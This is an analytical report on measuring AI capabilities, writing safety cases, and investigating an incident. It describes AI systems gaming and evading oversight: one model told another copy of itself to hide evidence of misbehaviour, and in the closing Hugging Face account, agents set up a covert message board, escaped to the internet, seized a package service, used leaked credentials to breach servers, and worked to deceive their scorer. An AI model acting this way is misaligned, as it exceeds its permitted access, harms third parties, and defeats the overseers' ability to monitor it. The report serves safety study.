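In November 2026, METR published a capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

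These tasks cover work that software cannot mark automatically, which the earlier suite left out. They rely on human markers, who may disagree about, for example, whether an evaluation is useful. A score therefore depends partly on who did the marking, which adds to the measurement error.

Records of real work offer another check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13 percent. Completion rates varied with the kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves a model to users.

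A model with an 11-hour horizon ought to do better than this on four-hour tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from such figures that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He attributes the gap, which he says is growing, to a bias towards tidy tasks with answers that software can mark.

However, part of the gap may come from whose working times are being measured. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, they are for people who already know the code. At the ratio Kwa and colleagues found, a job that takes an insider three hours might take a contractor 15 to 54 hours. A model with an 11-hour horizon based on contractors' times would be expected to fail more than half of such jobs, roughly as OpenAI's agents do. The ratio comes from a small set of jobs at one organisation, so it can't show that Naam is wrong. Finding out how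 much of the gap is real would require timing contractors and insiders on the same tasks.

### Ten attempts at a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model can attack. Its range "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Unlike shorter security puzzles that test one skill at a time, the range also tests whether a model can combine its skills over a long operation.

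In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in the model's development) completed it in 6 of 10. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports both results, but they do not by themselves show that the model became twice as good within weeks.

Ten attempts are too few to show that. The 95 percent interval for a true success rate leaves out rates that would make the observed result very surprising. If the true rate were 6.7 percent, a model would succeed three or more times in ten only 2.5 percent of the time. If it were 65 percent, the model would succeed three times or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time. The intervals are therefore:

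- 3 of 10: about 7 to 65 percent
- 6 of 10: about 26 to 88 percent

These intervals overlap a great deal, but that doesn't settle whether the two results differ, so it is better to test the difference directly. If the checkpoints were equally good and nine of the 20 attempts were bound to succeed, the newer checkpoint would get six or more of those nine successes by chance about 18 percent of the time. The results are therefore only weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better. Reliably detecting a rise from 30 to 60 percent would take about 40 attempts with each checkpoint, by the formula used for the biology trial.

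The results are much better evidence that a model *can* complete the whole attack on this range, because one genuine success is enough to show this and AISI recorded nine with Mythos Preview. AISI also reports that the newer checkpoint completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts may be plenty for a safety threshold based on whether a model can do something at all, but they are too few for one based on how reliably it can do it, or for a claim about how fast models are improving.

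AISI could get more information from the same attempts by using the number of steps completed, since a model that fails at step 30 is more dangerous than one that fails at step 3. AISI does plot the average number of steps completed against the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model processes, up to 100 million. The result also depends on the token limit, because a model that fails within one limit might succeed within a larger one, and a determined attacker could afford more tokens than a tester.

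Neither range gives a time horizon. Completing a 20-hour attack in more than half of the attempts is a result for one task, and METR has found that results vary a lot between tasks of the same length. The Decoder also describes AISI's test environment as saturated, so AISI faces the same shortage of harder tests as METR.

### Tests with wrong answers

The tasks can be faulty. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40. That is nearly a third of the suite, even though METR had selected these tasks for quality. Typical faults were confusing instructions, scoring errors and opportunities to cheat.

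SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming ability, had similar flaws. Its tasks come from real open-source projects, and people had already filtered them to remove any that were unclear or that software could not check. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 percent of those had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's tasks during training.

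These faults distort scores in opposite directions. About 82 of the 500 problems could mark a correct solution as wrong, which is 16 percent of the benchmark. A model that remembered a published solution, on the other hand, could pass without the skill that the problem was meant to test. A rise from 80 to 85 percent might then reflect better programming or better recall. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability usefully. (The 59.4 percent applies only to the problems it audited. The easier ones may well be sounder, since models were passing them.)

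Faulty tasks distort results most when a test is used to establish high reliability. METR estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, roughly the number that the 3/*n* rule requires for a failure rate of 1 percent. If 2 percent of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98 percent, and every model's 99 percent horizon would be measured as zero.

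### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use, and training can increase it. In an experimental training run in 2025, the measured rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent.

The effect on a test result depends on what the model does when it recognises a test. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10 percent of cases when it thinks it is in real use, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20.6 percent of tests, the testers will see misbehaviour in 7.9 percent of cases, which is close enough to the true rate for most purposes. If it recognises 90 percent, they will see misbehaviour in only 1 percent. They could correct the figure if they knew the recognition rate, but they usually estimate that rate from the model's written reasoning, and a model may recognise a test without writing that it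 has.

METR's more recent evidence is qualitative. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol showing substantial awareness of its situation and reasoning about the test environment. OpenAI also reported incidents to METR, including some in which the model tried to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

METR nevertheless found it somewhat reassuring that this misbehaviour was so easy to see, because if OpenAI could catch these faults, it would probably also catch worse ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR partly credits OpenAI's decision not to train the model on its written reasoning, since penalising bad reasoning could teach a model to hide it. METR would be more worried by a future model that showed far fewer faults, because the model might only have learned to avoid detection.

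This makes an improving score hard to interpret. Detected misbehaviour would fall if training had made the model safer, but also if training had made it better at hiding misbehaviour. METR thinks that testing before release cannot distinguish the two, and that outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

### Does a safety benchmark measure safety?

A test can also be precise and free of cheating but measure the wrong thing. Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues examined this possibility in *Safetywashing* (2024). They reduced dozens of models' scores on ordinary capability benchmarks to one number per model, using the combination of scores that captured the most variation between models. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's scores followed that number.

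Scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed capability, so a developer could improve its safety score simply by building a more capable model. Ren and colleagues called presenting such gains as progress on safety "safetywashing". Scores on other benchmarks had little relation to capability, or worsened as it rose. The researchers recommended that safety research focus on properties that do not improve automatically as models become more capable.

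If a benchmark's scores correlate highly with capability scores, the benchmark adds little information beyond them, so it is poor evidence that a company's safety work achieved anything. The benchmark may still be relevant to safety. If more capable models give fewer false answers about medicine, their users are safer, whatever the cause. The correlation also depends on which models the researchers compared, and the models of 2024 could not do much of what now causes concern.

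Later work has partly avoided the problem with better experimental design. In their study of AI agents doing alignment research, Chen and colleagues compared each trained model with the same model before training, so the gains could not have come from using a larger or newer model. This comparison is better evidence that a method works than a rising score across successive products.

A more capable model can behave worse. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was among the most capable models METR had tested, but it had the highest rate of detected cheating. A safety benchmark whose scores rose automatically with capability would not have shown this.

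### Uncertainty, reference tasks and a second laboratory

AI testers already meet some of the ordinary requirements of measurement science. A published result should state its uncertainty, including the uncertainty from the tester's own choices. METR's standard interval for GPT-5.6 Sol runs from 5 to 40 hours, which excludes both of METR's alternative estimates. The interval covers uncertainty from task selection and from chance in individual attempts, but not from the choice of rule on cheating. A fuller statement would give the range across all defensible rules, even if that range were too wide to be of much use.

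Reference tasks would show when changes to a test have shifted its results. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, its time-horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, though neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which makes progress look faster at least partly because of the tasks. METR handled a change in its testing software better, by running the same models on the same tasks under both systems. GPT-4o scored 9.2 minutes on the old system and 6.0 on the new one, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 289 and 270.

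Keeping a sealed set of tasks unchanged in every version of the suite would allow the same comparison whenever testers change the other tasks. Sealed tasks become less useful as models become able to solve all of them, so testers would have to replace them a few at a time and run the old and new tasks together for a while.

The requirement furthest from being met is that a second laboratory repeat the study. Fithian and ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data, which is a useful check on the statistics, but they could not check whether METR chose representative tasks or timed the right people. Another laboratory would have to write its own tasks to the same specification, time its own professionals and test the same models. METR says it has no rigid criteria for selecting tasks, so METR would first have to write that specification. The work would also be expensive, because the original study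 used 2,529 hours of human attempts.

Comparisons are also difficult because companies withdraw models. METR re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of its 33 earlier models on the new suite, partly because some were no longer available. An open-weight model would be a better reference, since both laboratories could keep an identical copy indefinitely and measure it alongside each new release. If their estimates of its time horizon differed by a factor of three, neither laboratory could conclude much from a new model's 20 percent lead.

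## Safety cases: from nuclear plants to AI training runs

A developer that knows its model's time horizon to within a few hours still has to argue from the evidence to a decision about whether to release the model. A safety case puts this argument in writing, so that a reader who doubts the conclusion can point to the step they reject.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts from a top claim, such as that a lift is acceptably safe for the residents of a particular building. Sub-claims divide the top claim into parts small enough to check, and evidence supports the smallest sub-claims. An argument explains why the evidence supports each sub-claim and why the sub-claims together support the top claim. Writers often leave the argument out because it seems obvious to them. Ten successful drop tests are evidence that the lift's emergency brake works, but only if the sandbags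 weighed as much as a full car and the rails were in their usual condition.

Many engineers draw the case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Each kind of element has its own shape:

| Element | Shape | Example from the lift |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The lift is acceptably safe for residents |
| Context | Rounded box | Eight storeys, with monthly maintenance |
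| Strategy (the argument) | Parallelogram | Argue that each known hazard is under control |
| Sub-goal | Rectangle | A car that overspeeds stops within one metre |
| Solution (the evidence) | Circle | The record of the ten drop tests |
| Undeveloped goal | Rectangle with a diamond below it | The landing doors stay shut unless the car is there |

Arrows run from each goal down to whatever supports it. The diamond is the most useful shape for a critic because it marks a claim that nobody has supported yet. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation. Some AI researchers use a similar notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence.

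### Piper Alpha and Nimrod

Britain formally introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965. They spread to the offshore oil industry after the disaster on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988, the night shift restarted a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas condensate escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that operators submit a safety case for each installation, and regulations in 1992 made this compulsory.

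The regulations require an operator to find its own major hazards and show, in a safety case, that it controls them. It may not run the installation until the regulator has accepted the case. Under the earlier, detailed rules, an operator could comply with every rule and still have a hazard that the rule-makers had not thought of.

The best-known failure of the method is the loss of Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force aircraft that already had a safety case. It caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. In his 2009 review of the loss, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely escaped and ignited on a hot air duct. The design had put fuel close to the duct for decades.

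Between 2001 and 2005, BAE Systems, the Ministry of Defence and the defence company QinetiQ had produced the Nimrod's safety case, which was meant to find dangers like this one. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified", and the people involved did not treat these gaps as a reason to stop. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the people preparing the safety case were documenting a conclusion they already held.

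Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety". The Nimrod's safety case had claims, evidence and signatures, so someone who checked only that these were present would have passed it. He recommended that the ministry rename safety cases "risk cases", so that their authors would look for risk. According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry considered and rejected this idea.

### A small case for an AI model

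In 2024, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues published a template for a "cyber inability" case, which argues that a model is not capable enough to add to the risk of cyberattacks. The short example below follows the same pattern. Its company, model and numbers are all invented.

The company wants to offer a model to the public. Its top claim is that, for the next six months, the model will not noticeably increase the number of small businesses that unskilled attackers break into. Four claims support this:

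1. *Risk models.* The company has identified every way in which a model could make a real difference to such attackers, such as finding a flaw in a server or moving from one machine to the next.
2. *Proxy tasks.* Any model able to help in one of these ways would solve at least one of 60 practice tasks.
3. *Test conditions.* The testers drew out the model's full ability. They gave it suitable tools and plenty of computing time, and switched off its refusals.
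4. *Results.* The model solved none of the 60 tasks.

If all four claims are true, the top claim follows. The second claim holds only if the practice tasks are *easier* than a real attack. A model that fails at the work of an elite state hacker might still help a beginner write a convincing phishing email, so failing only the hardest tasks would be poor evidence of safety.

The third claim needs the most argument. A log showing that the testers ran the model 600 times does not establish that they got its best performance. Feakins and colleagues find this kind of gap in the published template, where no argument connects the evidence to the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. In the miniature, the company might argue that its testers also trained a copy of the model on similar tasks and that the copy still failed.

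Suppose the company's next model solves 12 of the 60 tasks. The fourth claim is then false, and more testing of the same kind won't change that. The company could replace the tasks with harder ones and report a clean result again, but this would be legitimate only if it could show, on independent grounds, that the old tasks were too easy to matter. Otherwise, it would be changing the standard after seeing the result.

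Leading models have reached this point in real tests. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in nine of 20 attempts, so a cyber inability argument for that model would be hard to defend. The first of those successes came about 17 months after the template appeared. Companies added biological safeguards as a precaution in 2025, in effect admitting that they could not complete an inability case for biological risks either.

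A developer in this position must instead argue that the model can do harm but something prevents it. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues drafted such an argument in 2025 for safeguards against misuse. In it, the developer pays a red team to get past the safeguards, measures how much effort this takes, and estimates how many would-be attackers that effort would deter. This is harder than an inability case because the developer must estimate how determined its attackers are, whereas a model that can't do the task is no use even to a determined attacker.

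### How doubt accumulates

Suppose that the company is 95 percent sure of each of the four claims, and that they are independent. The chance that all four are true is

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

A reader who is 95 percent sure of each of the four claims should be only 81 percent confident in the whole argument. With twenty such claims, the figure would be 36 percent. To be 95 percent sure of the whole argument, the company would need to be about 98.7 percent sure of each of the four claims.

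The claims are unlikely to be independent. For example, if the model deliberately underperformed, the test conditions were inadequate and the practice tasks would not have caught a dangerous model. Even so, if each of the four claims has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 20 percent. Confidence that all four hold is therefore between 80 and 95 percent, and it reaches 95 percent only if the same underlying mistake causes all four errors.

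The 19 percent is the chance that the argument fails, not the chance of disaster. If it fails, the model may still be harmless, but the company has lost its stated reason for thinking it is. A second argument that doesn't depend on the first can restore much of the confidence. If two independent arguments each had an 81 percent chance of holding, at least one would hold about 96 percent of the time. But independence is again hard to achieve, because a model that hides its ability from testers might also behave well under the monitoring that a second argument relies on.

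Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's strict form of safety case, includes doubts in the case as *defeaters*, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or an argument. In the miniature, a critic might attach the defeater "The model recognised the tests and held back" to the third claim. The company then has to refute it with an argument and evidence, change the case so that the doubt no longer matters, or record it as a residual doubt for the decision-maker to accept or reject. A refuted defeater stays in the case, where later reviewers can see it and check whether the refutation still holds.

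Bloomfield and Rushby also argue that a safety case's writers should be so thorough that they expect no new information to change the conclusion. They want each step of reasoning to be logically valid before anybody attaches a probability to it, since multiplying 95 percents is pointless if the claims, even when true, would not establish the conclusion. That standard of thoroughness is extremely demanding for a frontier model. If new ways of drawing out a model's abilities appear every few months, an honest writer will expect new information to arrive. That is a good reason to give an inability case an expiry date, such as the six-month limit on this one.

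### The York critique

Most work on safety cases for frontier AI builds on two papers from 2024. One of these, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), aims to prepare companies and regulators for difficult decisions about whether to train and deploy advanced systems. It defines a safety case as a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, meaning billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. It describes four kinds of argument: that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one, and, for very advanced systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

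In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) cover a broader range of hazards, including AI helping people make weapons. They hold that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, where development includes design, training, fine-tuning and safeguards.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, the York researchers, object that this literature leaves out much of the method safety engineers use. Safety engineers traditionally start the case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. Most AI cases begin with a finished model and argue that it is safe because tests at deployment found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines also go through tests, including bird-strike tests, but the researchers say that this is only one step in the argument. Engineers rely mainly on the decisions they made during development to reduce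 the chance of harm.

The criticism best fits Clymer and colleagues, who concentrate on deployment decisions over a fixed "deployment window" and say only that developers could adapt their framework to training. It is less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who include development in their scope. The York researchers acknowledge that they discuss the earlier and later stages briefly.

The York researchers also read a 2025 AISI paper by Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments about a company's training and safety culture matter only for less capable systems. The York researchers think the opposite may be true, since people have to manage a powerful and opaque system with particular care. The STPA of the AI company's shutdown decision supports their view, since the failure came from commercial pressure, not the detector.

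### What a York-style case contains

The York researchers' alternative begins with the claim that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact in a stated setting. They leave the system, the impact and the setting blank for a developer to fill in. The argument then covers a list of hazardous events, two of which the researchers develop. One is that the model outputs dangerous material about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others.

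For both events, they argue separately over controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The weapons branch includes these sub-goals and the evidence that would support them:

| Sub-goal | Evidence the developer would supply |
|---|---|
| Steps before training limit what the model can output | Filtering the training data cut harmful outputs by X percent compared with earlier models |
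| Later training limits what it does output | Training on human feedback reduced harmful outputs by X percent |
| Written rules and oversight resist jailbreaks | Red-teamers needed more than X hours to find one |
| Malicious users cannot get access | Only verified users and identified organisations get sensitive kinds of access |
| Monitoring catches what gets through | Monitors detect harmful output at a rate of X percent |

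They also require the developer to state, alongside the hazard list, how confident it is that the list is complete. An inability case needs the same statement in its first claim, but a reader who sees only test results can easily forget that somebody chose what to test.

A case like this makes it harder to ignore the side effects of a safeguard. In the York researchers' example, a developer cannot remove every dangerous fact from the training data, so it trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Some harmful answers still get through, so the model needs another kind of training. But training on human feedback may make the model more sycophantic. The person responsible for the risk then has to explicitly accept the sycophancy or pay for another remedy.

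The X's show how much is missing. The York researchers offer the example as an illustration and do not claim that any model meets it. More seriously, most of the evidence in the table is test results. An engine designer can calculate how much more force a thicker blade will bear, but an AI developer who filters the training data has to test the model to find out what difference this made. So even a safety case that covers a model's whole life would depend heavily on tests, with all their problems, until developers better understand how training produces behaviour.

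Even so, those tests would provide more information than a single round at the end. If filtering the data had no effect on the model's dangerous knowledge, a developer could find out in time to change the data. A model that behaves well in the final tests for no reason the developer can identify also gives more cause for suspicion than one whose behaviour improved after each measure that should have improved it.

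*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Habli and other colleagues, is a fuller version of the York approach. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case considers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness, and states the trade-offs. An integrated case connects the ethical, social and technical parts, so a reader can trace a claim about people's safety down to the component it depends on. A grounded case follows established practice, in particular by considering the setting and demanding more assurance where the risk is greater.

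Suppose a hospital wants to use a frontier model to summarise patients' notes. A test showing that 99 percent of summaries are accurate would support only one low-level claim. The hospital would also have to argue that doctors notice the inaccurate summaries when they are busy, that the summaries are no worse for patients who speak little English, and that the benefit justifies giving the model private records. The model's developer would have to leave most of this to the hospital because it does not know the doctors or the patients.

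### Does writing a case reward advocacy?

Ryan Greenblatt (2025) argues in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* that companies should publish risk reports instead. He expects that arguing a model is safe would put researchers in the wrong frame of mind. He thinks the effect would be worse at an AI company, because it would probably carry on even if nobody could write a good case, and would want the case to make the company look as good as possible.

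He proposes a risk report that would collect all the significant evidence for and against risk. It would cover incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees, and dangers that the evidence is too thin to rule out. It would not have to state how large the risk is. Outside experts without a financial interest would review it and say whether the company had removed anything important before publication.

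Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who developed STPA, warned in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. The Nimrod safety case is a clear example, and Haddon-Cave proposed "risk cases" to try to prevent this bias.

Greenblatt himself gives the best counterargument, which is that a developer should have to show that its system is safe, and asking only for a report drops that requirement. Evidence about advanced AI will often be sparse, and companies can hide unfavourable evidence or decline to look for it. As with the biology trial, the burden of proof can therefore decide the outcome. A developer would have to stop if it had to show safety, but would go ahead if it could wait for proof of danger.

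He agrees about who should carry the burden of proof. He doubts it will have much effect, because he expects companies to write bad cases and doubts that a bad case would provoke strong action. He would still let a company include a safety case in its risk report for others to criticise.

Feakins and colleagues reply that he is attacking safety cases done badly. A good case collects evidence about risk throughout development, which is much of what he wants. A reader on the blog of Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation that published his post, doubted that the name would make much difference. The reader argued that researchers who would leave an extreme danger out of a safety case would probably leave it out of a risk report too.

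Much of this depends on who can reject the safety case. A North Sea operator that writes a bad one may not be allowed to operate, so it has a reason to look for its mistakes before the regulator does. An AI company that writes a case for its own managers has less to fear from a bad one. As long as that is true, Greenblatt's proposal is the safer choice for publication, because outsiders can do more with evidence than with a polished conclusion. His objection is weaker against using a case internally, where someone has to make a decision and should be able to explain it.

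### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has adopted something close to this proposal. In October 2025 it published a pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that its models, acting on their own aims, would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk from the models it was then using to be very low but not completely negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with this conclusion but disagreed with parts of the argument.

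That review is more useful than simple approval would have been. If a reviewer accepts the conclusion but not some of the steps, their confidence must rest partly on something other than the written argument, such as a general belief that current models are not capable enough to do much damage. That belief could weaken when a more capable model is developed, even if the written argument stays the same.

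Anthropic's February 2026 policy made Risk Reports a regular requirement. The first report under this policy was 104 pages long and covered the catastrophic risks one by one, including sabotage. The policy also provides for outside review in some circumstances. Anthropic uses the reports when deciding whether to release models, but they do not automatically stop a release, so they leave open the burden-of-proof question that Greenblatt's critics raise.

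A report organised by type of risk can also omit the risk that matters. Readers could better judge whether it has if Anthropic listed the risks it considered and left out, with a sentence or two explaining each omission. This would take little work, and outsiders who disagreed would have a specific statement to dispute.

### OpenAI's cases for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea before a model is finished. OpenAI now thinks a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier RL training run, because an agent can do damage outside the company while still in training.

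OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It concedes that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each new level of capability. Its guidelines have three parts: technical safeguards, operations, and incident investigation.

The technical part covers how a model learns, what it can access and how it is monitored. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI wants AI agents and people to look for flawed training tasks that would reward a model for cheating. Developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set limits beyond which work on the model cannot proceed. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to disguise it. Testers should use versions of the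 model saved during training to attack its sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment meant to contain it. The company should store records of agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter.

Monitors should have high recall, meaning they catch nearly all misbehaviour of known kinds, even if that produces false alarms. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically. The pause doesn't depend on the team's decision because they might be tempted to wait, which was the main danger in the STPA of a shutdown.

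The operational part is meant to ensure that someone argues against the safety case. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the procedure. A different team member writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the case and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case, and safety counts in performance reviews.

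The dissent report resembles a list of defeaters, and it partly answers Greenblatt because at least one person has the job of finding evidence against the conclusion. But the dissenter, the training team and the leaders with vetoes all work for a company that loses time when a run stops. OpenAI could make the arrangement more convincing by publishing how many runs dissenters objected to and how many leaders stopped with a veto. A procedure that stopped no runs over several years would deserve suspicion.

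After a serious incident, the third part requires researchers to look for the cause in the training, for example by repeating part of it with one element removed to see whether the misbehaviour disappears. OpenAI says it will publish the findings. The safety cases are for an internal oversight body and auditors, who must have enough access to check them.

These guidelines address part of the York critique, since a case that covers training data, grading and containment deals with decisions made during development. But the Indian Express notes that they apply to RL training and leave out deployment, both inside and outside the company, which is the opposite of the gap the York researchers criticised. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review at each stage from research to public release, along with layers of safeguards. Linking the training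 case to those reviews would bring it closer to a case for the whole life of a model.

thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is that they work by listing things to guard against, and a capable model may do something that isn't on the list. He would also count an incident from the moment a model intends or attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. Airlines learn a great deal from near misses, and a company that counts only successful escapes would have little to learn from until its safeguards had already failed.

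Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI resumed frontier RL training on 1 October, three days after it published the guidelines. That is very little time to write a safety case, have a colleague challenge it and get several senior approvals, though OpenAI may well have started before it published. In November the company said it had introduced safety cases as a process, and it describes the assessments by outside organisations that it agreed to that month as complementing them. Outsiders would have to read a case to judge its argument; they can't do so from an announcement that the company writes them, much as the Royal Air Force couldn't judge the Nimrod's case from a signature.

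The guidelines also call for a plan to pause all affected runs if somebody finds a new problem, such as a security flaw, that could invalidate their safety case. METR and Redwood Research announced on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Any safety case that relied on those systems to contain a model would need to be rechecked against each vulnerability.

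## The Hugging Face incident: investigation and repair

A safety case argues in advance that a system won't cause an accident. If one happens anyway, investigators must find out which part of the argument was wrong, and civil aviation has a well-developed way of doing this. Under international rules, accident investigations are meant only to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) runs the investigation, independently of the airlines, the manufacturers and the aviation regulator. Its staff take custody of the flight recorders. The companies lend experts, but the board decides what to examine and writes the conclusions. It can't force anyone to follow its recommendations, so it tracks the response to each one and publishes the result. Pilots can also report near misses confidentially to NASA.

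In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents mounting an attack without authorisation. The two main accounts, both published on 26 August, are a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

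### Two months of warnings

On 8 May, during a training run, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that required files it could not access. The agent kept trying, and eventually tried to break into an internal service that supplied agents with software packages, but failed. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note on the same service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned.

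Several people at OpenAI saw parts of what followed:

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet, with help from the message board | An internal team noticed the board and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the package service and probed the research network | Responders traced an alert to a cyber evaluation, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
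| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it went down | Responders discovered the takeover, took the service offline and rebuilt it with fixes |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations |

The fixes closed the route that the responders knew about. Agents found another within about a day of the restart.

### Who noticed the breach

The evaluation was ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a specified software vulnerability to capture secret data. OpenAI had switched off the models' usual cyber safeguards to measure their full ability. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a new message board and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

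On 10 July an agent found login credentials that 14 Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and shared them on the board. The next day, agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. They eventually ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from the first server to administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. An experimental model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

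Hugging Face detected and contained the attack. It announced the breach on 16 July and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI found the connection through an alert about something else. On 19 July its security tools flagged unusual activity by agents that were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI therefore learned of its role nine days after the break-in began, and told the public a day later.

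### What the agents were after

Hugging Face's staff thought the agents were looking for the test's answers in its datasets. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who worked on the company's analysis, was struck that the agent wasn't trying to break things. OpenAI also says the agents were looking online for solutions.

METR instead thinks the main aim of the attack was to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret data for any of their tasks. But they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject an answer they had obtained improperly. They spent most of the next few days on joint projects to deceive the scorer, and the attack grew out of one of these. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check that worried the agents, so they could have handed in the answers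 they already had and passed.

METR has better evidence of the agents' motives than Hugging Face does, because METR could read the agents' messages and reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer a purpose from what the agents did on its servers. But METR had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that it says are often unreliable, so its account of individual agents deserves some caution.

The disagreement affects which repairs would work. If agents aim to get the answers, a developer can respond by hiding the answers better. If they aim to fool whatever marks their work, stricter marking might only lead to more elaborate deception. METR also found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned task, so clearer instructions alone would probably not have stopped them.

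### Causes at four levels

After the incident, OpenAI searched its training records for similar behaviour and found that training had rewarded it. In one task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the software offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and was rewarded. Such out-of-bounds probing became more common during one training run that contributed to the experimental model. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as frequent but became more serious.

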